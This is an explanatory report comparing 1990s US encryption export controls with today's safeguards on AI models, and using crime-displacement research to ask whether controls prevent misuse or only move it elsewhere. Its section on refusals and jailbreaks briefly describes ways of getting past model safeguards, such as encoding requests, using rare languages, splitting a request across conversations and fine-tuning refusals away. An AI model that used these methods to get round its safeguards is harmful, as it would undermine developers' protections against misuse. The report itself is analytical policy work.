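# Lessons from encryption controls for safeguards in general-purpose AI models

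## Encryption, AI models and the controls built into them

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States tried to slow the spread of strong encryption. It required export licences and promoted the Clipper chip, a device with built-in government access. Companies and governments now have a comparable problem with general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A model that helps with chemistry homework or software repair may also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, decide whether the public may download them, and control who may use the ones they run themselves.

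Encryption and large AI models are both general-purpose technologies, and nearly all of their uses are legitimate. That is why people who disagree about AI safeguards keep going back to the history of encryption controls. Some take it as a warning that such controls mostly burden honest users, while others think AI differs in ways that could make controls work better.

### Keys and key length

An encryption program uses a key, a string of ones and zeros (bits), to turn a readable message into text that looks like noise. The recipient uses the key to recover the message. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a strong encryption system to a well-made combination lock on a safe. A burglar who cannot feel or hear the lock's workings has to try one combination after another. A strong encryption method,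 or cipher, likewise offers no shortcut, and it has too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. Nobody can prove by inspection that a cipher has no shortcut, so key length sets only an upper limit on the cipher's strength.

Key length is the number of bits in the key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. In the mid-1990s, US rules generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38.

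A real machine gives these numbers some meaning. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group better known as the EFF, built a computer that tested more than 88 billion keys a second. At that rate:

- Trying every 40-bit key takes about 12 seconds.
- Trying every 56-bit key takes about nine and a half days. The EFF machine found the 56-bit key it was looking for in 56 hours, roughly a quarter of the way through the range.
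- Trying every 128-bit key takes about 10^20 years. A billion such machines working together would still need several times the age of the universe.

Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting with a stronger 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. They saw no practical or economic reason to build products with differing levels of protection, but companies did so because of the export rules. Export-grade encryption was deliberately weakened by vendors so that they could sell their products abroad.

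The weakening could be a small change to a program, as it was in the export edition of Navigator, Netscape's web browser. The edition's encryption functions had no inherent limit on key length. The program generated 40-bit secret keys and, where it needed a longer key, filled the rest with material that it sent unencrypted. A free patch called *Fortify for Netscape* made the browser use 128-bit keys whenever possible. Netscape itself later offered an official upgrade from its international edition, which by then used 56-bit keys, and the file was 36 kilobytes according to InternetNews' *Netscape Provides Encryption Upgrade*.

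### Models and weights

An AI model is also a computer program, but it learns its rules from data instead of having developers write them by hand. Developers build a network of simple processing units and expose it to enormous amounts of text, images and other data. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Those strengths are numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

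*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That spending produces the model's weights, which are stored as a set of files.

A developer can keep a model's weights or publish them. With a served model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and modify them. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data or the training process. For control, the weights are what matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia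 AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer who publishes weights loses the ability to gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans, or on legal documents to make it better at drafting. Developers also use fine-tuning to add safeguards to a model, and other people can use it to remove them.

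### Refusals, classifiers and jailbreaks

A refusal is a trained response in which a model declines a request it classifies as harmful. To train this behaviour, developers typically have people rate the model's answers, then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The behaviour is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so a copy of the weights includes it.

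In this setting, a classifier is a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model, reads requests or answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how the company set the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic made them block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through. This margin also blocks some legitimate users' work.

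A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of writing a request in Morse code or in a language that is scarce in the training data, and of splitting it into pieces. Someone who wants to start a car without its key might ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. Many leading models now resist most of the tricks in their list, but people keep finding new ones. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a few specific tasks, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

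Fine-tuning, unlike jailbreaking, changes a model's weights and can permanently remove its refusals. Someone with an open-weight model can do either. The user of a served model can usually only write prompts, though some providers sell fine-tuning that they supervise.

### Why both are hard to restrict

The first difficulty is that harmful and ordinary uses rely on the same function. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee advising the US government pointed out that an encryption product that protects a company from information theft is equally available to terrorists. The committee also thought it misleading to set privacy against security, since encryption that stops economic espionage or keeps intruders out of the power grid also serves law enforcement and national security.

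Export officials could sometimes get round this by looking at what a product was for. The rules let vendors export encryption of any strength in products intended only for banking or money transactions. That was possible because such a product did one job, whereas a chatbot does thousands. A safeguard has to sort a chatbot's requests one by one, often without the facts needed to decide. A request to find security flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from the people who maintain the software or from someone planning to attack it. Questions about weak points in a country's defences against biological attack might come from a health ministry or from an attacker.

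The other difficulty is that encryption software fits on a disk, which can be copied any number of times. Keeping ciphers secret did not work for long either. RC2 and RC4, the two ciphers that US rules favoured for 40-bit exports, belonged to one American company, but both had appeared on the internet by 1996. Published model weights spread in the same way. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but they cannot remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

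Leading AI models are much harder to make and run than encryption software, which weakens the parallel. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description and run it on a home computer, but nobody can do that with a leading AI model. Tse and colleagues note that even after publication, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, so they expect the misuse risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This is probably the best reason to think that controls on AI could last longer than controls on encryption did. How much longer depends on how quickly other developers publish models of similar ability, and late in 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

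### Two different aims

The encryption controls and the AI safeguards were also meant to do different things.

US encryption policy was meant to keep other people's communications readable to the government. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the export rules had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world, so that intelligence agencies could keep intercepting and reading foreign messages. The other was to let the government see and influence what companies were developing, since vendors needed its permission to export. Intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run whatever they did. Key escrow, the idea behind the Clipper chip, was meant to preserve similar access at home. Users would get strong encryption, but a copy of the key, or the means to recover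 it, would be held for government use.

AI safeguards are meant to stop particular harmful tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's added safeguards prevent it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Anthropic also released the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, with a different level of safeguards. This arrangement closely resembles Netscape's two editions, but Netscape held back protection for the buyer, while Anthropic held back the model's help with dangerous tasks.

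Limits on encryption strength and refusals by AI models succeed under different conditions. A 40-bit limit was useful to an intelligence agency only while the people it was watching kept using 40-bit products, and it worked best if they gave the choice little thought. If they switched to something stronger, the agency could no longer read their messages. A refusal is obvious to the person who receives it, and it succeeds if that person never gets equivalent help elsewhere. Weak encryption also exposed every honest user to anyone else who had the computing power to search for the key, whereas an unnecessary refusal wastes an honest user's time or leaves a security team without a tool it needed.

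The legal tools used for encryption and AI have nonetheless begun to overlap. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls, the main one used to restrict encryption, on two Anthropic models for about two and a half weeks.

### Where the controls sit

A built-in control is a restriction that is part of a product or service, such as a browser's inability to make long encryption keys or a model's refusal to write an intrusion tool. A law against computer intrusion, by contrast, penalizes what somebody does with the product. Decisions about release belong with built-in controls because they determine who will be able to remove the other controls.

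| Where the control sits | Encryption in the 1990s | AI models now | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product | 40-bit limit in exported software; government access in the Clipper chip | Refusals trained into the weights | Anyone who holds a copy and can alter it; for a served model, only the provider |
| In the decision to release it | Export licensing of strong encryption | Keeping the weights private | The government or the developer, by allowing release, which nobody can then undo |
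| In the service around it | No close equivalent for software on the buyer's own computer | Classifiers, identity checks, monitoring, account bans | The provider |

The last column matters most. Netscape's limit and a model's refusals are both built into the product, and both are weak once the user has a copy of it. The patch removed the browser's limit. For open-weight models, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed protections against misuse. Users cannot alter the refusals in a served model, although a jailbreak may still get around them. However, a thief who copied the private weights could remove the safeguards as easily as anyone with a downloaded model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

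Even a control that nobody can remove applies to only one product. The person it stops may give up or may switch to another product that does the same job without the control, such as a foreign encryption program in 1996 or an open-weight model today. The vendor cannot tell which happened, because it sees only a lost sale or a blocked request. When does a built-in control prevent misuse rather than move it to another product?

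## How to tell prevented misuse from displaced misuse

Since at least the 1970s, criminologists have studied whether controls prevent crime or displace it, because a new lock or police patrol may only send offenders a few streets away. One of the best-documented cases involves a control built into cars, a mass-market product.

### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement occurs when a control moves misuse to another product, place, time or method instead of preventing it. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, explains how this works for crime. If a town gates the alleys behind its houses, burglars might go in at the front, break into shops instead or turn to street robbery. When a control is built into a product, people who misuse the product are most likely to switch to one without the control or use a method that gets around it.

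Displaced crime can do less harm than the original, as when robbers turn to petty theft, or more, if offenders turn to worse crimes or more vulnerable victims. Evaluating displacement therefore requires some measure of how serious the displaced incidents are, as well as a count.

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond what the measure covers. Offenders rarely know exactly where a new measure stops, so they may also stay away from places or targets that it does not protect.

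### The displacement quotient

To look for displacement, researchers count crimes before and after a measure in three areas. The target area is where the measure applies, and the displacement area is where offenders would most plausibly go instead, often a ring of streets around the target. The control area resembles the target but lies beyond the measure's influence, so it gives an idea of what would have happened anyway. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined the counts into one number, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, writes it in this form:

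WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

- A0 and A1 are the numbers of crimes in the target area before and after the measure.
- B0 and B1 are the numbers in the displacement area.
- C0 and C1 are the numbers in the control area.

The second bracket is negative if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area, which means the measure worked. The first bracket is the same comparison for the displacement area. A positive quotient indicates diffusion, and a quotient above 1 means the displacement area benefited more than the target area. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement undid part of the gain, while one below −1 means displacement outweighed the gain.

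Guerette reports crime counts from a police project in a neighbourhood of mostly rented housing in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The quotient is (157/318 − 178/308) ÷ (110/318 − 207/308), or −0.084 ÷ −0.326, which is about 0.26. Guerette prints 0.411, which does not match these counts. The surrounding area gained about a quarter as much as the target. If crimes there had risen to 220, the quotient would have been −0.35, and the project would have lost about a third of its benefit to displacement.

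The quotient is meaningful only if crime fell in the target area. Otherwise, Bowers and Johnson argue, nobody can attribute displacement to the measure. The result also depends on the choice of control area and on whether researchers looked in the right place for the crimes that moved. Cahill treats the quotient as a descriptive statistic that indicates whether displacement occurred, not how many crimes moved.

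### How often researchers find displacement

In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. Across 574 checks, displacement (crime shifting elsewhere or changing form) appeared in 26% and diffusion (crime also falling beyond the measure's target) in 27%. These are shares of checks, not of crimes. Offenders switched to a different kind of target in 33% of the checks for it, and switched method in 22%. Switching targets is probably the closest match to switching products. In 13 studies that allowed a direct comparison, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the fall in crime in the target area. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a review of measures covering larger areas, also found displacement uncommon.

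The true rate of displacement may be higher, because some offenders move to places whose police don't share data or to crimes that victims seldom report. Weisburd and Green (1995) argued in *Measuring immediate spatial displacement* that conventional studies are poorly suited to finding displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the measure's main effect. Many of the evaluations in the 2009 review also had weak designs.

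An average across such different measures is a poor guide to any one of them, so it helps to know who switches. According to Guerette, whether offenders switch depends on how motivated they are, what they already know how to do and how close the next opportunity is. A casual shoplifter will not cross town because the local supermarket has tightened its security. A career criminal may learn a new technique, but even determined offenders lose time doing so. Guerette warns that much of this theory remains untested, but it suggests that displacement could be common in software, because the next product may be one download away and someone who can use one chatbot can use another.

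### Steering locks in Britain and West Germany

A steering lock jams a car's steering wheel when the key is out. West Germany and Britain both adopted steering locks to prevent car theft, but they introduced them in different ways. That difference created the clearest natural experiment with a control built into a mass product. Webb (1994) compared the results in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*.

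West Germany required an anti-theft device on new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles from July 1961. Owners of vehicles already on the road had until the end of June 1962 to fit one. In 1963, the first full year in which all these vehicles had the device, motor vehicle thefts were 20% lower than in 1960. The 63% fall in car thefts given in older accounts comes from comparing a 1960 count that included motorcycles with a 1963 count that left them out.

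Britain relied on an agreement with manufacturers to fit locks only to new cars, starting with new models in 1970 and extending to all new cars in 1971. Between 1969 and 1973, new cars' share of thefts in the study sample fell from 20.9% to 5.1%. The locks protected the cars that had them, but the risk of theft for older cars nearly doubled, and vehicle thefts nationally rose by 42%. Thieves could still find plenty of cars without locks, since only 37% of cars in London had one by 1973.

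The comparison between West Germany and Britain is imperfect. West Germany tested its car locks centrally, while Britain did not. In 1971, London's police reported that officers moving illegally parked cars could get past many of the British locks. Theft may also have been rising in Britain anyway, which would explain some of the extra risk to older cars.

West Germany had some displacement too. Theft of mopeds and motorcycles grew until it made up 70% of vehicle thefts in 1980. The rules did not cover the slowest mopeds, and thieves could wheel a locked motorcycle away by lifting its front wheel. When a helmet law later sharply reduced these thefts, thieves did not go back to cars. Webb mentions the suggestion that protecting every car within a year had broken young people's habit of stealing cars. Young people in Britain could keep practising on older cars.

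The British steering locks did most to stop people taking cars for temporary use. Over the following decades, a growing share of stolen cars were never recovered, which suggests that professional theft for profit (or insurance fraud) was taking over. The Home Office concluded in *Reducing criminal opportunity* (2016) that steering locks had slowed the rise in vehicle theft but not stopped it. Manufacturers then added other devices, the most important of which was the electronic immobiliser.

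### Engine immobilisers

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch theft records for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had made the device standard in different models in different years, so its effect could be separated from those of a car's age, its model and the general trend in theft.

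The working paper version of *The engine immobiliser* reports a 72% lower theft risk for cars with immobilisers and a 26% higher risk for older cars without them, for a net reduction of 46%. These figures are coefficients from a logarithmic model read directly as percentages, which exaggerates large reductions. An exact conversion gives 51% lower, 30% higher and 37% net. The published version (2016) puts the net reduction at 40%, which is the better figure to use. The working paper's estimate of displacement to older cars is imprecise, but the overall benefit is clear.

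A theft that moves from a protected car to an unprotected one lowers the first group's theft rate and raises the second's, so a simple comparison of the two groups overstates the net reduction in theft. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that thefts of US cars with immobilisers fell 80% relative to a matched control group. If some thieves moved on to cars in the control group, that figure overstates how many thefts the immobilisers prevented. Comparing misuse of an AI model that has safeguards with misuse of one that does not would have the same problem.

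The immobiliser's effect on theft was about twice as large for the cheapest cars as for the rest, and van Ours and Vollaard could not distinguish it from zero for executive cars. Professional thieves could steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. Thieves took about ten years to find a way to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Van Ours and Vollaard saw no sign that thieves moved to motorcycles, whose theft rate had been falling since at least 1995, though that does not rule out some switching.

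Software differs from cars in ways that probably make displacement worse. An immobiliser protects the thing a thief wants, so a thief who cannot start one car has to find another. Encryption limits and AI safeguards restrict a tool, and someone who finds a substitute can use it against the same victim. Displacement to unprotected cars also faded because those cars wore out, whereas people can keep copying an old program or a set of model weights. But a weaker AI model may be unable to do what the misuser wanted, while a stolen older car still drives.

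### A formula for harm prevented

A simple formula brings these factors together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers used with it are invented:

harm prevented = N × b × (1 − d × r)

- N is the number of attempts at misuse.
- b is the share of attempts that the control blocks.
- d is the share of blocked people who switch to a substitute, a similar product without the control.
- r is how well the substitute serves them, from 0 (useless) to 1 (just as good).

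Suppose there are 1,000 attempts at misuse and the control blocks 90% of them. If 70% of the blocked people switch to a substitute that is half as useful, the control prevents 1,000 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 585 units of harm, where one unit is the average harm from one successful attempt. If 90% switch and the substitute is just as good, it prevents 1,000 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 1) = 90 units. The provider would record 900 blocked attempts in both cases.

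Better blocking barely helps in the second case. Raising the block rate from 90% to 99% would prevent only 9 more units, whereas halving the substitute's usefulness would raise the number prevented from 90 to 495. The control's benefit depends on the controlled product's added capability, meaning what it lets a misuser do beyond what the best available substitute allows. The closer r is to 1, the smaller that added capability is.

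If researchers could count harm instead of crimes, d × r would equal the displacement quotient with its sign reversed. The product is 0.35 in the first example, which corresponds to the −0.35 in the altered Lancashire case. It could exceed 1 if the substitute led to worse harm, for instance because nobody monitored its use, and the control would then do more harm than good. The formula does not account for diffusion.

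It also leaves out the burden on legitimate users. Suppose the 1,000 attempts arrive among a million ordinary requests, and the control wrongly blocks 1% of the ordinary ones. That makes 10,000 wrongly blocked requests, or about 17 for each unit of harm prevented in the first example and 111 in the second. The equivalent burden for immobilisers was modest. According to *The engine immobiliser*, averting one theft meant fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros, and drivers only had to take out the key.

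The formula also leaves out delay, so it counts harm that happens three years late the same as immediate harm. Delay is useful if defenders use the time, for example to repair the software an attacker would have exploited, and it was one of the stated aims of US encryption policy. Including delay would mean estimating d and r for each year, because substitutes improve and people learn where to find them.

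Each quantity needs different data:

| Quantity | Data needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts | A count of attempts, including those the control missed | Intent is often unclear, and providers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies |
| b, share blocked | Records of blocked and missed attempts, or tests by people trying to get past the control | Testers may be more or less skilled than real misusers |
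| d, share who switch | Interviews, criminal cases, or traces of the same people using other products | The provider loses sight of people who leave |
| r, quality of the substitute | Trials in which people try the same task with each product | Safe test tasks may not resemble the real ones, and new substitutes keep appearing |
| Burden on legitimate users | Wrongly blocked requests and what they cost | People who give up seldom report it |
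| Value of delay | When an equally good substitute appeared, and what defenders did before then | Nobody knows when it would have appeared without the control |

The share of blocked people who switch is usually the hardest number to find, for AI as for street crime. Even without it, a good estimate of r gives the minimum amount the control prevents, as long as the substitute is no more harmful than the original product. If every blocked person switched, the control would still prevent N × b × (1 − r), or 450 units in the first example. In the second example the minimum is zero, so the control would prevent something only if some blocked people didn't switch.

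## How US export licensing limited encryption

The US government controlled which encryption products companies could sell abroad, but no US law limited the encryption that Americans could use at home. The export controls nevertheless gave the government considerable influence over both markets. For most of the 1990s, whether a product needed an export licence depended mainly on the length of its keys. Officials raised the limit from 40 bits to 56, made a growing number of exceptions for favoured customers, and largely stopped using key length as a criterion in January 2000.

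### Munitions and dual-use goods

The US State Department licensed exports of munitions, while the Commerce Department licensed exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that almost all demand for encryption after the Second World War was military, so the government put all encryption on the munitions list. Most of it stayed there long after banks and computer companies began to need it.

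The choice of list mattered because the State Department had much more freedom to refuse. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the committee report discussed earlier, compares the two systems:

| | Munitions list (State) | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for a decision | No limit | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
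| Equivalent products from foreign suppliers | Officials could ignore them | Officials had to consider them |
| Review by a judge | None | Available |
| What the government approved | Usually each export | Usually the product, once |

The third row concerns foreign availability, the extent to which buyers abroad can get an equivalent product from suppliers the control doesn't cover. Under the munitions rules, officials could block a sale even if the customer would buy the same thing elsewhere.

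A company applying to the State Department for an export license usually had to name the final customer, which was difficult for software sold through resellers. It then waited weeks or months for a decision. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on applications.

The controls had exceptions before 1992. In 1990 the government moved products that used cryptography only to check identities or detect tampering to the Commerce list, because they did not keep data secret. The State Department also generally licensed strong encryption for banks' internal use and for American-controlled firms abroad.

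For everything else, officials used strength to distinguish civilian encryption from military encryption. Diffie and Landau compare this to classifying guns by calibre, which works reasonably well because hunters have no use for artillery. But encryption that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

### The 40-bit fast track

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on a quicker route for mass-market software. A product that qualified moved to the Commerce list, and its maker could then sell it abroad without a licence for each sale. The main conditions were technical:

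- The product had to encrypt data with RC2 or RC4, using 40-bit keys.
- It could not encrypt the same data with both ciphers, which might have made the result harder to break.
- If it used public-key cryptography to deliver the 40-bit key, the public key could have at most 512 bits. (Public-key methods let strangers agree on a secret key, and need much longer keys for the same strength.)
- Neither the user nor another program could be able to change the encryption.

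To check a product, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key. The vendor encrypted the data and sent back the result. If the result matched the known answer, the product qualified automatically. The department published the conditions in a newsletter instead of a formal regulation, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

The condition about users turned out to be hard to enforce, as the Australian patch *Fortify for Netscape* showed.

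Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month with the crudest method, which made it poor protection for a company's product plans or personnel files. Yet even this weak encryption would have been a serious obstacle to the NSA if a few percent of the world's messages had used it. An interception system has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, too little time to break a 40-bit key. The system could record every encrypted message while encryption was rare, but not once there were too many of them.

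### Weaker products at home

The export limit also weakened products that never left the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau, so it needed a product it could export. It could have made a stronger edition for Americans, but two editions cost more to develop and had to work with each other. Foreign customers would also have seen that theirs was the weaker one. Adding encryption at the end was difficult too, because security works best when developers design it in from the start. Many companies therefore built one product that met the export limit.

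Diffie and Landau, critics of the controls, argue that the government came to use them at least as much to limit encryption at home as to limit it abroad. They concede that companies would have paid to produce separate editions for the American market if customers there had wanted security enough. The export rules probably had such a large effect at home partly because most American buyers didn't care much about security.

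Netscape kept two editions of its browser, but the one with stronger encryption was harder to get. *Re: Fortify* (1998), a mailing-list message, quotes Netscape's download page, which told Americans to complete an eligibility declaration before downloading the browser with strong encryption always on. Computerworld New Zealand's *Netscape offers added security browser* reported that switching also meant downloading a whole new browser until Netscape released a small upgrade file. Americans who skipped these steps used the same weak encryption as users abroad.

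### From 40 bits to 56

In November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). At the end of that year, the Commerce Department took over export licensing for all encryption except products designed for military use. The transfer helped industry less than it first appeared to. Commerce had the more lenient system, but the order removed much of that leniency for encryption. It gave the Justice Department a vote on export decisions and removed the duty to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, though the Commerce Secretary could still do so. Clinton had determined that exports could harm national security even where such products existed, and that the government could not debate the evidence in public or in court without revealing secrets.

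Officials could refuse a licence even if, in terms of the formula for harm prevented, the substitute was just as good and everyone blocked would switch to it. A refusal could still make sense if the aim was delay, or if most foreign buyers would use whatever came with their American software. This discretion also meant that nobody outside the government could test the claim that the controls were working.

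The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the Commerce Department rule that carried out the order, kept a seven-day review for 40-bit mass-market software. It also let companies export 56-bit products from January 1997 to the end of 1998 if they promised to develop or market products with key recovery. Key recovery was a form of key escrow that would let officials read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. Products that already had it could be exported with keys of any length.

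Besides making this promise, the company had to submit a business and marketing plan describing its research, its products and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys. Every six months, the bureau checked the company's progress against the plan's milestones before renewing the permission. The government was now using export licensing to influence what companies built next, as well as to keep existing products from leaving the country.

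In September 1998, before the two years were over, the government announced that companies could now export 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan to all but seven countries, which it accused of supporting terrorism. By then the EFF's machine had broken 56-bit encryption. Diffie and Landau call the change too little, too late, because customers had come to expect 128-bit keys.

The same policy allowed keys of any length for certain customers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) named insurers, health organisations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and set different country limits for each. The details show how hard it was to restrict a general-purpose technology by customer. The health category excluded military hospitals and foreign drug and biochemical manufacturers. An online shop could use strong encryption for orders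 and payments, but not for general messaging or messages between its customers.

### Server-gated cryptography

Banks had already received a more inventive exception. In June 1997 the Commerce Department let Microsoft and Netscape put 128-bit encryption into browsers they sold abroad, provided that it worked only with approved servers. The general name for this arrangement is server-gated cryptography. Microsoft (1997) described how its version would work:

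1. A bank installed a special digital certificate, an electronic credential, on its web server.
2. When a customer connected, the browser checked whether the server had the certificate.
3. If it did, the browser switched on 128-bit encryption. Otherwise, the two computers used the strongest encryption normally available to both, which was generally 40-bit.

A customer in Ecuador could therefore use the same browser with strong encryption to pay a bill and weak encryption on the next website. The customer did not have to apply for anything because the government had approved the bank. In July, the security company VeriSign received permission to issue the certificates after a review involving the NSA and the FBI, according to AP-Dow Jones News Service's *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs* (1997). By September, Microsoft (1997) reported that more than 20 banks planned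 to use its system, in countries including Mexico, Italy and New Zealand.

The banks did not have to use key escrow. Microsoft explained that banks were already legally required to keep transaction records and had a history of handing them over in response to lawful requests. Police could therefore get a customer's transactions from the bank without breaking the encryption. This made banks unusually easy to trust, and the argument would have been weaker for a private email service.

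Approval also gave the government continuing power over the customer. In *Re: Verisign gets export approval* (1997), a critic on a mailing list wrote that VeriSign would revoke a bank's certificate if the government stopped approving of the bank, and that this could destroy a business that had come to depend on secure connections. InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates* reported that VeriSign later extended the certificates to the groups favoured by the 1998 policy.

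Server-gated cryptography was an early form of vetted access. Everyone received the same product, but only approved organisations could unlock its full strength. AI companies do something similar when they offer vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions, which is called trusted access. Microsoft and Netscape had to put the lock in software on the customer's computer, but an AI company can keep it on the company's own computers.

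### PGP and the printed book

Key-length limits worked best on companies that sold products and could lose their licences, and worked badly on individuals who gave software away. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed and soon spread over the internet.

Federal prosecutors treated this as a possible illegal export. Diffie and Landau report that a grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year and that the case ended without charges or an explanation. They suspect that the outcome was partly due to a book in which MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program. The typeface was chosen to be easy for a computer to scan, so a reader abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The government did not try to stop the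 book, perhaps because it expected to lose a case about press freedom.

A 1996 Commerce Department rule made the distinction between printed and electronic source code official. It exempted encryption source code printed in a book but covered the same code on a disk, even if the code was already public. The department reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Posting code on a website that people abroad could reach counted as exporting it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.

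The bureau had a practical reason to be strict about electronic source code, since anyone could raise the key-length limit in a 40-bit program and rebuild it if its source code were published. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, concluded that there was essentially no legal way to send encryption source code out of the country electronically, except to Canada. Hecker also read the rules as covering programs that contained no encryption but had an interface designed for adding another party's encryption.

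US export licensing was a particular problem for open-source software, which programmers in many countries write together and share as source code. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves, so the export rules mostly determined who wrote the encryption.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three people challenged the distinction between paper and disks in court, arguing that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The courts disagreed with one another, and the rules changed before any of the cases settled the question.

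Philip Karn applied to export a book containing encryption source code and a diskette of the same code. The State Department allowed the book and refused the diskette. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington sided with the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The court held that the government was regulating the diskette for what it could do, since machine-readable code would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to encrypt their messages. Karn argued that the algorithms were already widely available abroad or were weak enough for the NSA to break. The court declined to consider this displacement argument, calling it a foreign policy dispute. After encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department, the case returned to the district court, which ordered a hearing on whether the diskette was materially more useful than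 the printed code for making a working program.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, and at first also required one for an academic paper describing the method. In his case, a district court in California ruled that source code was speech, and struck down first the State Department's licensing rules and then the Commerce Department's.

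In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the encryption export rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, considered almost no limit at all. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a working tool, which most people used to protect messages rather than to express ideas.

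On 30 September, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the May opinion. The larger panel never heard the case. After the Commerce Department issued new rules in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original judges, and the department told Bernstein that he could now post the code online. The withdrawn opinion has no force as precedent, though people still cite it as the ruling that made code free speech.

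Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code but would need a licence for the programs. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley 209 F.3d 481 (6th Cir. 2000)*, Junger also worried about admitting foreign students to the course. The worry came from what is now called the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

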